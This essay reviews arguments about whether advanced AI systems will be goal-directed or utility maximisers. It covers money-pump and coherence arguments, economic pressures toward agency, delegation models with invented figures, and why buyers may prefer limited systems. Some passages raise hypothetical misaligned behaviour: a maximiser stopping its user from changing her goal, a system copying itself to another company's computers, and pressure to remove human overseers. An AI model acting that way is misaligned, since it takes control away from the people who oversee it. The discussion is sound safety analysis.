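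In the comments below the essay, Shah objected that the proposal proves too much. Many of his relatives can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. A reply compares the laptop to a mouse, which the definition should count as goal-directed even though mice aren't dangerous. On this view, the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes.

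Shah's objection works against the version about what is best for a particular person, but not against the version about the shortest program, since the relatives' ignorance doesn't affect that program's length. However, no general method exists for finding the shortest program, and its length can vary by a fixed amount with the choice of programming language. Fernandez's proposal explains well what is wrong with calling the twitching robot a maximiser. It is less useful for judging an unfamiliar system, because comparing the system's behaviour with a maximiser's requires already knowing a lot about how the system behaves.

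### The money pump

Nothing physical can be exactly a utility maximiser. The best-known reason to expect that advanced AI will still resemble one is the *coherence argument*, which holds that a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function will sometimes throw away things it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, set out the standard version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The argument gives the AI a practical reason to care about expected utility, which is to avoid such losses.

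AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the argument with fruit. Suppose that a system prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It also prefers any fruit to none, and will pay a small amount to exchange a fruit for one that it prefers. If it starts with an apple and one euro, and each exchange costs a cent, a trader can do the following:

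| Exchange offered | Fruit held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | €1.00 |
| apple and 1 cent for a quince | quince | €0.99 |
| quince and 1 cent for a pear | pear | €0.98 |
| pear and 1 cent for an apple | apple | €0.97 |

The system accepted every exchange because it preferred what it was getting, and it now has the same apple and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has one cent left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

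Avoiding circles is not enough to make a system a maximiser. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a system's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness:* given any two options, the system prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
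- *Independence:* if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble in which X is one of the prizes to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than having Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The circular preferences over fruit break only transitivity. To conclude that a capable system will be a maximiser, one also needs to show that systems can be made to lose out if they break any of the other conditions, and to give a reason to think that capable systems won't lose out this way.

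The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest defence in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He offers what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but does not claim one for continuity. Bales explains that a system can violate continuity without being certain to end up worse off. One example is a system that will never accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small the risk or attractive the prize. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the disaster, and the same to avoid a chance of one in a million or one in a billion. The system gets a little safety for its penny every time, even if paying might look foolish.

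Some people would want an AI to behave this way. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers training a system with a reward that penalises it for running too great a risk of killing someone, whatever else it achieves. Even where a coherence argument implies that refusing to kill is a serious mistake, refusing would earn this system more reward than killing, so its training would give it no reason to become a maximiser of expected value. *Absolutist AI* concludes that coherence arguments assume a reward that depends only on how valuable the outcomes are. If developers drop the penalty and reward only the final result, the pressure to maximise expected value returns.

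### The egg and the album

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" as proof that a system will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless its preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses. Some results about betting do, but they limit what people can believe, not what they can want. For example, someone who thinks that rain is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it doesn't. She would then be certain to lose 20 cents. The complete class theorem does connect maximisation with avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that the system's preferences are complete and transitive.

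Thornley concentrates on completeness because a maximiser must have complete preferences, and because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume them. A system can lack complete preferences even if it always picks something when it has to choose, because it can choose without having compared the options. Thornley imagines someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make her prefer that pot. But the extra dollar might make no difference. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*.

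A person with gaps in her preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer what she has to the album. He then offers her just the egg for the album, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the egg again but has lost the dollar.

But she didn't have to accept. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, since she didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that it works against every money pump for completeness, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades she will face, and she can predict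 her own later choices. He argues that if she lacks that knowledge or foresight, her losses may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than any fault in her preferences.

The policy requires her to remember the past. Someone who thinks a rational agent should consider only the options still available could object that she has no good reason to refuse the egg, which is no worse than the album. That may be a fair objection to the policy as a standard of rationality. But Thornley is making a claim about what advanced systems will do, and it's hard to see why a system wouldn't remember the past if doing so could save it a dollar. In a footnote, however, Bales says he suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the purpose is to model how an AI will behave, though he doesn't argue the point at length.

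Completeness matters a great deal to whether a system pursues stray opportunities. If a maximiser is exactly indifferent between two outcomes, adding a cent to one gives it a reason to prefer that one, and perhaps to act. A system with a preferential gap between the outcomes might still prefer neither after the cent is added, and so have no reason to act. Thornley's argument offers only limited reassurance, though, because a system that followed his policy would avoid waste and could be extremely effective at getting whatever it did prefer.

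### What consistency costs

Even if there were a money pump for each of the four conditions, capable systems might not bother to protect themselves from all of them. Bales argues that full protection would probably cost more than it is worth. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce exactly the kind of circle that the fruit trader exploits. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

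| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board circular preferences, even though each director's own preferences are consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because these circles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

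Bales also notes that a money pump does no harm unless somebody knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the offers. A swindler can also lie to a perfectly consistent system. Developers might therefore do more good by teaching the system to understand the stock market, for example, than by removing its inconsistencies. Consistency also uses computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on Bales's work to argue similarly that maximising expected utility is not always a rational use of limited resources.

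Some evidence even suggests that the pressure can work in the opposite direction. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions. This may be because a more intelligent creature notices finer distinctions and forms preferences about more things, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent.

He concludes that the original argument fails, but that a weaker claim may hold. Competition and training might push AI systems to behave approximately like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but it leaves the most worrying cases unsettled. A system that makes thousands of purchases a day will have many chances to lose money through inconsistent prices, and its developers will have many chances to notice. It won't have been corrected in this way for a situation that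 arises for the first time, such as its first chance to copy itself to another company's computers.

### Coherence as a force

Before she wrote her counterarguments, Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence does bear on what AI systems will do. She accepted Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argued that coherence can still matter by making a behaviour less likely, even if it doesn't make it impossible.

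She also argued that looking consistent from outside is not enough. In her example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that rates this sequence of purchases above all others. But suppose the bot internally has preferences for a gym membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

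Grace describes three ways that reason could have an effect. The system might reform itself, its makers might correct it or select a more consistent version, or more consistent systems might beat it in competition. For a system to reform itself, according to AI Impacts, it has to be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely losses have to be large enough to be worth its attention, and the prospect of loss has to motivate it to become coherent. If any of these conditions is missing, the system may have an incentive to reform itself without doing so.

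If reform does happen, Grace expected it to make systems more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. For example, a system might trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It would want much the same things as before, but waste less in getting them. Its earlier inconsistency was wasteful in the same way as two people taking turns driving toward different places, who cover less distance in any direction than either would alone.

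This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah's construction shows that coherence is irrelevant, since few processes of reform would produce a robot whose goal is to twitch. But Grace did not know how strong the force was, and she noted that it had failed to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The force might not apply at all to a system with nothing inside it resembling preferences.

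By 2022 Grace had also become less sure where a system would end up if it reformed its incoherent preferences. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Grace points out that the new preferences are just as incoherent as the old ones. Apples still rank above pears by way of bananas and oranges, and pears still rank above apples.

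| Exchange | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| apple for pear | pays | pays |
| pear for orange | pays | swaps for nothing |
| orange for banana | swaps for nothing | swaps for nothing |
| banana for apple | pays | pays |

A trader can still lead the system round in a circle, but now collects two payments each time instead of three. A system that judged its reforms by how fast it was losing money might count this as progress and stop reforming, though it could have escaped the cycle completely by reversing its preference for pears over apples. Grace guesses that corrections fail less often than they help, but says she doesn't know. Experiments are needed to find out how coherent capable AI models have become.

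### One robot under four descriptions

The practical differences are clearest in what each description would lead someone to expect of the same delivery robot.

| Description | On familiar roads | At a new kind of road closure | Passing an open garage with a spare battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed in the behavioural sense | Delivers reliably | Delivers only if the range in which it is reliable includes such closures | No prediction |
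| Weak pseudo-agent | Delivers reliably | Copes if its existing rules happen to fit, and otherwise fails | Probably drives past |
| Maximiser that values only on-time deliveries | Delivers as reliably as its abilities and beliefs allow | Takes whichever action it believes gives the best chance of delivery | Takes the battery if it expects that to improve the chance at all |
| Maximiser of some unspecified utility function | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

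## The case that economic pressure favours systems that achieve outcomes

Most people who buy a delivery robot will care whether the parcels arrive, not which of these descriptions fits the robot. Shah had argued that coherence does not force an intelligent system to pursue goals, but in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) he still expected advanced systems to pursue them by default, because of economic efficiency. He added that people could choose to look for other designs that are equally efficient.

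"Economic efficiency" covers several separate pressures, and they don't all favour the same kind of system.

### Customers with goals of their own

People have goals, at least sometimes, and they pay for things that help achieve them. The first step of Jenner and Treutlein's argument relies on little more than this. They expect people to build systems that are goal-directed in the behavioural sense because people want to use them to get things done.

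Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, makes a similar point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that a program that only predicts or advises is a substitute for the result people actually want. People want to find a particular photo, not to have a low error rate on a standard set of labelled photographs, and they would rather be at their destination without having driven than get good driving directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies try to make their systems act more independently because it makes business sense and users want it.

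This argument shows only that a person and an AI system together will be directed at a goal, as Shah pointed out. He imagined a person who decides each morning what the system should do, while the system plans only for that day. The pair could achieve a great deal even though the system had no long-term goal. (He didn't claim that this would be safe.) But he thought that if the system were much more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to leave most or all of the decisions to it, and then the system would look goal-directed by itself. Jenner and Treutlein don't need that further step, because they apply their argument to the combined system, such as a traveller who reliably gets to Lisbon with good planning software.

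Customers' goals provide no support for maximisation, and in one respect they count against it. If the traveller decides to go to Porto instead, she wants the software to stop pursuing Lisbon immediately. A maximiser whose utility function depended only on her reaching Lisbon would have a reason to stop her from changing the booking. Shah suggested that an assistant that takes its goals from a person and drops them when she does is less goal-directed than one with a goal of its own, and would lack some of the usual reasons to seek resources and protect itself. Most utility functions would not produce the readiness to change goals that the traveller is paying for.

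### The price of staying in charge

Grace herself grants that handing over an objective saves the work of deciding how to reach it. Keeping a person in charge also takes time, and Branwen shows how much this can matter using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision a trading program makes, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

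It follows that the person becomes more expensive as the system improves. Suppose that a clerk needs one minute to approve each decision a system makes, and that neither works on the next decision until both have finished with this one:

| Time the system needs | Decisions per hour with the clerk | Decisions per hour without the clerk | Increase from removing the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 6 | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
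| 1 minute | 30 | 60 | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 55 | 600 | 11 times |

A firm that keeps the clerk gives up little of its possible output if it has the slowest system, but more than nine-tenths if it has the fastest.

The clerk might still be worth keeping if she catches enough errors. Branwen expects this benefit to shrink too, and cites advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program, but still helped a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

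Chess suits this argument unusually well because the program's objective, checkmate, is exactly what its human partner wants, so she doesn't need to watch for it doing something she doesn't want. In most jobs, that is part of the reason the person is there.

### Sixteen against one

Economists have a standard way to weigh a system's better information against its imperfect objective. They imagine a *principal*, who has the right to make a decision, and an *agent*, who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, use a common version in which the best decision for the principal is a number θ (theta) that only the agent knows. If the decision turns out to be y, their losses are

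principal's loss = (y − θ)²
agent's loss = (y − θ − b)².

The principal would like y to equal θ. The agent would like it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's *bias*.

Suppose a baker sells an average of 20 trays of bread a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and has to decide each evening how many to bake. An AI system uses the weather and local events to predict exactly how many she will sell, but its developers trained it to avoid empty shelves, so it always orders one tray too many.

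- If the baker decides alone, her best choice is 20 trays every day. Her expected loss is the average squared distance between sales and 20, which is the variance, 4² = 16.
- If the system decides, she has one tray too many every day. Her loss is the square of the bias, 1² = 1.

On a day when she could sell 26 trays, the baker would have baked 20 and lost 36, while the system bakes 27 and loses 1. Delegation is better whenever b² is less than the variance, or equivalently, when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation. The variance here is 16, so the baker should delegate even to a system that orders three trays too many every day (b² = 9), but not to one that orders five too many (b² = 25).

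Worryingly, the more a system knows that the buyer doesn't, the more bias she should tolerate. If the standard deviation of sales were 10 trays, she would gain by delegating to a system that was wrong by nine trays every day. A buyer could know that a system's objective differs from hers and still do better by letting it decide.

### Asking for advice instead

The baker could instead ask the system for a forecast and make the decision herself. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegation with this kind of advice and showed that a principal prefers to delegate as long as her conflict of interest with the agent is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

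When the agent gives advice, it has a reason to exaggerate. If the baker believed every forecast, a system biased towards one extra tray could get it by forecasting 27 when the true number is 26. If she always subtracted one, the system could forecast 28. Alonso and Matouschek build on a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that such an agent can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the true number lies in. The ranges are wider for larger numbers, because a biased agent's requests for large numbers are less believable.

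Suppose that sales are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range about 14 trays wide, which has a standard deviation of 4. If the system's bias is one tray, the most it can credibly tell the baker is which of three ranges tomorrow's sales will fall in, and the highest is nearly nine trays wide. Her expected losses for different biases are:

| System's bias, in trays | Baker decides alone | Baker asks, then decides | System decides |
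|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 25 |

Advice helps when the bias is small, but in this example delegation helps more. When the bias is large enough to make delegation a mistake, the system's advice already contains no information. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025), which also allows the principal to decide alone, similarly describes communication as not very effective in this evenly spread case.

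These results depend on the strong assumption that the adviser chooses its words to bring about the decision that best serves its objective. A forecasting program might instead report its best estimate of how many trays the baker will sell, and she could then bake exactly that number and lose nothing. So the model's argument against advice already assumes a system that resembles a maximiser, at least in how it communicates with its owner. The comparison of 16 with 1 doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns only how many trays the system orders.

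Dessein also found that a principal who keeps the right to veto the agent's decisions typically does worse than one who doesn't, unless the principal's and agent's interests conflict very sharply. One reason, according to Alonso and Matouschek, is that agents who expect their superiors to overrule them may act strategically, and the firm then makes poor use of what they know. A fixed limit works better. Many firms let managers approve investments up to a certain size and send larger ones to their superiors. Alonso and Matouschek show that when the bias is small, such a rule is best under almost all common assumptions about θ. If the baker forbade the system to order more than 26 trays, one fewer than the most she could ever sell, her expected loss would fall from 1 to about 0.9.

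### What the bakery leaves out

The model can also allow for the mistakes that real systems make. If the system's forecasts had a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the error's variance of 4 would raise the loss from delegation to 5, still far below 16.

It is harder to allow for the variety of decisions that people might hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal who shares the agent's aims but isn't sure how good its beliefs are. It shows that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she trusts the agent totally, meaning that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects the same. Few people trust anybody that much, but the baker can still sensibly let the system choose the number of trays while she handles any renegotiation of her lease herself.

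She may also hand over more authority than she intends. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this literature to AI systems that support managers' decisions, warns that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to approve. The combined system of managers and AI is still directed at an outcome, but the AI has more influence over which outcome than the organisation chart shows.

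The model supports goal-directedness only in the behavioural sense. Economists describe the agent as maximising its own payoff, but the baker's loss depends only on how many trays the agent orders. A long list of fixed rules, such as "order 17 on a wet Monday", would be worth just as much to her if it produced the same orders. The model also gives the agent the same small bias every day, so it can't represent a system that orders almost the right amount for years and then does something far worse in an unusual situation.

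### Moves that nobody had thought of

Buyers sometimes want a result without knowing how anyone could get it. Shah's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert commentators, and it won the game. Shah thought that pursuing a goal was one of the few known ways for an AI system to exceed human performance.

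Branwen's account of how AlphaGo learned helps explain why. The program first learned to predict the next move in a large collection of human games. It then played against itself, with victory as the measure of success, and improved from professional strength to well beyond any human. A move better than the one the human chose counted as an error in the first stage, but as an improvement in the second if it led to more wins. Self-play also took the program into positions that had never come up in the human games.

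The ability to act can matter even where there is no human record to surpass. Branwen imagines a data set of random robot-arm movements. Gripping an object takes a long and delicate sequence of movements, so the data would probably contain no successful grips. A program that could only study the data would then have no examples to learn from, but one that controls the arm can try its most promising sequence, see how close it came and try a better one.

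Branwen concludes that the best agent will always be at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better wherever other actions help. The argument assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when other actions don't help. It also leaves out the extra cost of building and training the agent, which Branwen admits can be high.

Much of Branwen's evidence, however, concerns small "actions", such as a neural network choosing which part of a picture to examine closely or which examples to train on next. These choices improve performance, but a program that examines the blurred corner of a photograph twice needn't have any goal beyond labelling the photograph correctly, and a company could sell it as an ordinary tool. The examples show that it is useful for programs to make choices while they work, but they fall well short of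 showing that buyers need programs that pursue outcomes in the wider world.

Still, the demand for new methods favours systems that are closer to maximisers than those favoured by the customer's goals or the baker's savings. AlphaGo is valuable because it compares many moves by a single measure and plays the one that scores best, whether or not a person would have considered it. Grace's household robot, with its huge collection of reflexes, lacks this ability. A buyer who wants unfamiliar solutions therefore has a reason to pay for a wide search.

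But the search can have narrow limits. AlphaGo searches only over moves on a Go board, not over ways to distract its opponent or get a faster computer. Shah noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward, typically works in separate episodes, so we should expect a system to pursue its goal only until the current episode ends. An episode is one game for a Go program but might be several years for a system doing a chief executive's job, and ordinary trial and error would require a great many episodes. AlphaGo's success is therefore good evidence that something like maximisation is valuable within limits set by the designers, but much weaker evidence that buyers need it anywhere else.

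### When the other side has one too

An objective can be hard in itself, like preventing all diseases, or become harder because someone is trying to stop you. Jenner and Treutlein discuss Grace's example of a political party that uses AI to win an election. A system that places advertisements extremely well might be enough to win without being at all dangerous. But if the other party has a similar system, winning against it is a harder objective.

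A simple formula shows how this can continue. Suppose that a party's chance of winning equals its own campaigning strength divided by the total strength of both parties:

| Situation | Own strength | Rival's strength | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party uses AI | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Only one party uses AI that triples its strength | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Both parties use it | 3 | 3 | 50% |
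| One party triples its strength again | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The party now needs a strength of 9 for the 75% chance that a strength of 3 once gave it, and it will need 27 if its rival catches up again. A reliable system can therefore become unreliable without changing, because its rival has improved.

In a comment on Shah's essay, the researcher Wei Dai argued that goal-directed systems are efficient without extra design work, whereas the designers of any alternative have to achieve efficiency and safety together. He thought competitive pressure might make the alternatives closely resemble goal-directed systems anyway. Shah replied that any chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, though he allowed that people might underestimate the chance or build the system anyway in a race.

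Unlike the other pressures, rivalry has no natural stopping point. A household with a robot that tidies reliably may never need a better one, but a campaign as good as last year's can lose if its rivals have improved. Where only relative performance counts, buyers keep wanting more than adequate results, which is some reason to expect systems that search harder for any remaining advantage. But this applies only to particular markets, such as elections, warfare and financial trading. Even there, the pressure is on the whole organisation rather than on each system it uses. A party could stay competitive by buying a better set of fixed rules every year, at least until its rivals found something that no set of rules could match.

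### Planners, but not maximisers

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also expected usefulness to drive the development of AI, but he expected it to favour a property stronger than reliably achieving outcomes and weaker than maximising. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines *agentic planning* as using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat and a robot that twitches at random don't. The definition doesn't require a system to maximise expected utility, plan all the time or keep the same objectives in every circumstance.

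He is mainly concerned with planners that also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that their models of the world are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and their surroundings. He gives three reasons to expect people to build such planners.

He gives most weight to the usefulness of such systems. Designing a successful experiment or selling a new product means getting a particular result in a complicated and unfamiliar setting, often with little room for trial and error. Choosing actions by predicting their results is a powerful and general way to do this. A business or an army that wants help with strategy will also want a system that understands its rivals and recognises the sources of power available to it.

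Even where a task doesn't need planning, building a planner might be the cheapest way to automate it. For example, it might be more efficient to train one system that understands the world broadly and adapt it to many jobs than to build a separate system for each. Carlsmith makes the comparison that if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for tables that don't burn.

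Planning might also appear as a by-product of training. Developers could train a system to do something that doesn't seem to involve goals, such as predicting text, and the system could learn to plan internally because planning helped with the predictions. The developers might not be able to tell that this had happened. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely if planning is very useful, so this reason depends partly on the first.

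He is cautious about this. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI system will need for a task from the abilities humans use. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that someone might have expected them to need. He would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful for any of the tasks people want done.

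A company might also get the benefits of planning without building one system that does all of it. Carlsmith imagines automating the strategic work of a chief executive with several separate systems. One generates plans, and another predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for further systems. Together they plan how to raise the company's earnings, though none of them need be trying to do that individually. The company could give some of these jobs to people, who could then check what the other parts were doing. Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful safeguard, but he also finds it plausible that firms would come under pressure to replace those people as the systems around them became faster.

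## The case that buyers will prefer systems that stop well short of maximising

Carlsmith's imagined company comes under pressure to replace its people because they are slow. But a system that does anything it can to raise earnings may have drawbacks, and Grace thinks these will limit what buyers want. She accepts that a utility maximiser would take over more of the planning than a weak pseudo-agent, which reliably promotes an objective while acting less like a maximiser than a human does. However, the argument for catastrophe assumes that maximisers are very hard to use without causing great destruction, and she points out that this would give people a reason not to build them.

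Losses that fall short of catastrophe can also put buyers off, and users will suffer them whenever they can't specify everything they care about. Suppose a family tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. A maximiser that valued only tidiness might throw away a half-finished jigsaw, or lock the back door to stop the children bringing in mud. The family could add rules about jigsaws and doors, but they might think of each rule only after something had gone wrong. They could reasonably prefer a less inventive robot that left a few socks on the floor.

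### A robot made of reflexes

Such a family could instead buy something like Grace's tidying robot, the one built from if-then rules. She compares the full set of rules to a vector field, which is like a weather map with an arrow at every point showing the wind's direction. Each point on the robot's map is a complete arrangement of its body and surroundings, and the arrow shows how every part should move next.

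This robot doesn't compare possible futures, so it will throw away the jigsaw only if its rules happen to lead there. Its mistakes will also tend to recur in the same situations, and somebody can change the rule that causes them. A maximiser that was banned from throwing away jigsaws might hide them in the attic instead.

Grace sees a similar preference in how people treat one another. She says employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who try to advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She calls this evidence minor and anecdotal, and the preference probably depends on the job. A bank wants a cashier who follows the procedure for large withdrawals, but a company losing its market may want a chief executive who tries something new.

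She also described what an economy might look like if the pressure towards maximisation were weak. Most demand would be for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which produced text or pictures on request without trying to bring about any outcome in the world. Many other systems would be vaguely agentic, and a few would be at least as agentic as humans, but those few would make up a small part of the economy. Companies that wanted to build non-agentic systems would have no trouble doing so.

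### How far a buyer would go

To examine Grace's claim about buyers, suppose a firm can choose between four versions of a system, each closer to a maximiser than the one before. All figures are invented and are in thousands of euros a year.

| Version | Gain to buyer | Harm to buyer | Harm to others | Net value to buyer | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes no initiative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
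| 2. Follows fixed rules | 60 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| 3. Plans within its task | 80 | 15 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| 4. Close to a maximiser | 90 | 60 | 100 | 30 | −70 |

The firm does best with the third version, which is worth 80 − 15 = 65 to it. Moving to the fourth would gain it 10 but cost it another 45. Once the harm to others is included, the second version is best, with a total value of 50. Grace likewise expects buyers to choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people, but she sees no reason to think they will choose a very high degree of it.

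Grace gives no figures of her own, and the result depends on the harm to the buyer rising faster than the gain. Several things could change that:

- *Liability.* If the firm had to pay for more than 40% of the harm to others, it would choose the second version. At exactly 40%, the second and third versions are both worth 53 to it.
- *Rivalry.* Suppose competitors bought the fourth version, and this cut the firm's gains from the second and third versions to 30 and 40. Each would then be worth only 25 to the firm. If its gain from the fourth version stayed at 90, that version would be worth 30 and become the best choice.
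- *Better control.* If engineers reduced the harm that the fourth version does to its user from 60 to 20, the firm would buy it, because it would now be worth 70. The total value to everyone would still be −30.

The last case complicates one reader's encouraging reply to Jenner and Treutlein. The reader argued that "reliably" achieving an outcome already implies control, because an AI system can help a person achieve their goals only if the person can direct it. Commercial pressure therefore favours power that people can direct. Modern cars are much more powerful than early ones but also safer, because safety technology improved even faster than power.

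The comparison supports Grace's view that customers care about more than performance. But cars also became much more powerful, and good brakes presumably made people more willing to buy fast ones. Better control of AI could lead buyers to choose systems closer to maximisers. This would be fine if the control also protected everyone else, but buyers have less self-interested reason to pay for that protection.

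### Harms that buyers don't notice in time

Car makers can also learn from crashes, since one crash doesn't destroy every car or stop engineers from designing a better one. Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that people probably won't build AI systems they know will lead to bad outcomes. They think things can still go badly where *iterative design* (building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it) fails.

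Jenner and Treutlein describe two ways iterative design could fail. People might not notice that outcomes are getting worse, and might slowly drift into a world that contains almost nothing of value. Or the methods for controlling AI systems might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with irreversible results. Jenner and Treutlein think it quite likely that iterative design will fail too soon, though they call this a potential crux on which people could reasonably differ.

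With these invented figures, the firm's choice depends on how much of the harm it notices. If it notices only a fifth of the harm that each version does to it, it counts 3 instead of 15 against the third version and 12 instead of 60 against the fourth. The third version then seems to be worth 77 and the fourth 78, so the firm buys the fourth and gets a true value of 30 instead of 65. The firm makes this mistake whenever it notices less than about 22% of the harm.

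A sudden failure would be even harder for the market to prevent. If a system did little harm for ten years and then caused an irreversible disaster, buyers' experience in each of those ten years would have suggested it was a good purchase.

Sometimes people can see a harm, or could easily find out about it, and want the product anyway. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the examples of AI systems that make games more addictive, surround people with comfortable opinions, and make messages appealing whether or not they are true. Drexler expects advanced AI to have enormous scope to please the people it harms. If a customer doesn't mind the hours she loses to a game, those lost hours won't lead her to buy a less addictive one.

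In the discussion below Jenner and Treutlein's reply, a more optimistic reader observed that people already deal with large companies and states that are in some ways smarter than they are. Clever marketing had sometimes led him to buy a bad product, but he was still much better off than he would have been in the Stone Age. The answer was that pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want, such as sales, can make them better off for a while, but might eventually make them worse off if companies pursue it hard enough. Systems that write honest reviews might protect consumers against systems that write irresistible advertisements, but it isn't clear that the two would balance.

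Grace's argument is therefore convincing for harms that are frequent, visible and borne mostly by the buyer, such as lost jigsaws, but much less so for harms that are slow, delayed or borne by strangers.

### Instructions for one day at a time

Another way to stop short of maximising is to leave the long-term goals to a person, as in Shah's example, where someone gives a system new instructions each morning.

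Grace argues that a system with only short-term goals might be safer, because even a maximiser has a strong reason to transform the world only if its goals give enough weight to the distant future. A person who cares most about winning the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't spend that time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. Similarly, a system whose goals concern only today's results has little use for resources that take a year to acquire.

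The faster a system is, though, the more work it can do in a day. Suppose the person needs ten minutes to give her instructions, and the system then works for eight hours. She takes up about 2% of the total time. If a later system does the same work 48 times as fast, it finishes in ten minutes, and she takes up half the time. She can bring her share back down to 2% by giving it eight hours' work again, but this is now 48 times as much work as before, and may involve planning that would once have taken months. Shah thought that very powerful optimisation over even a single day would probably be unsafe.

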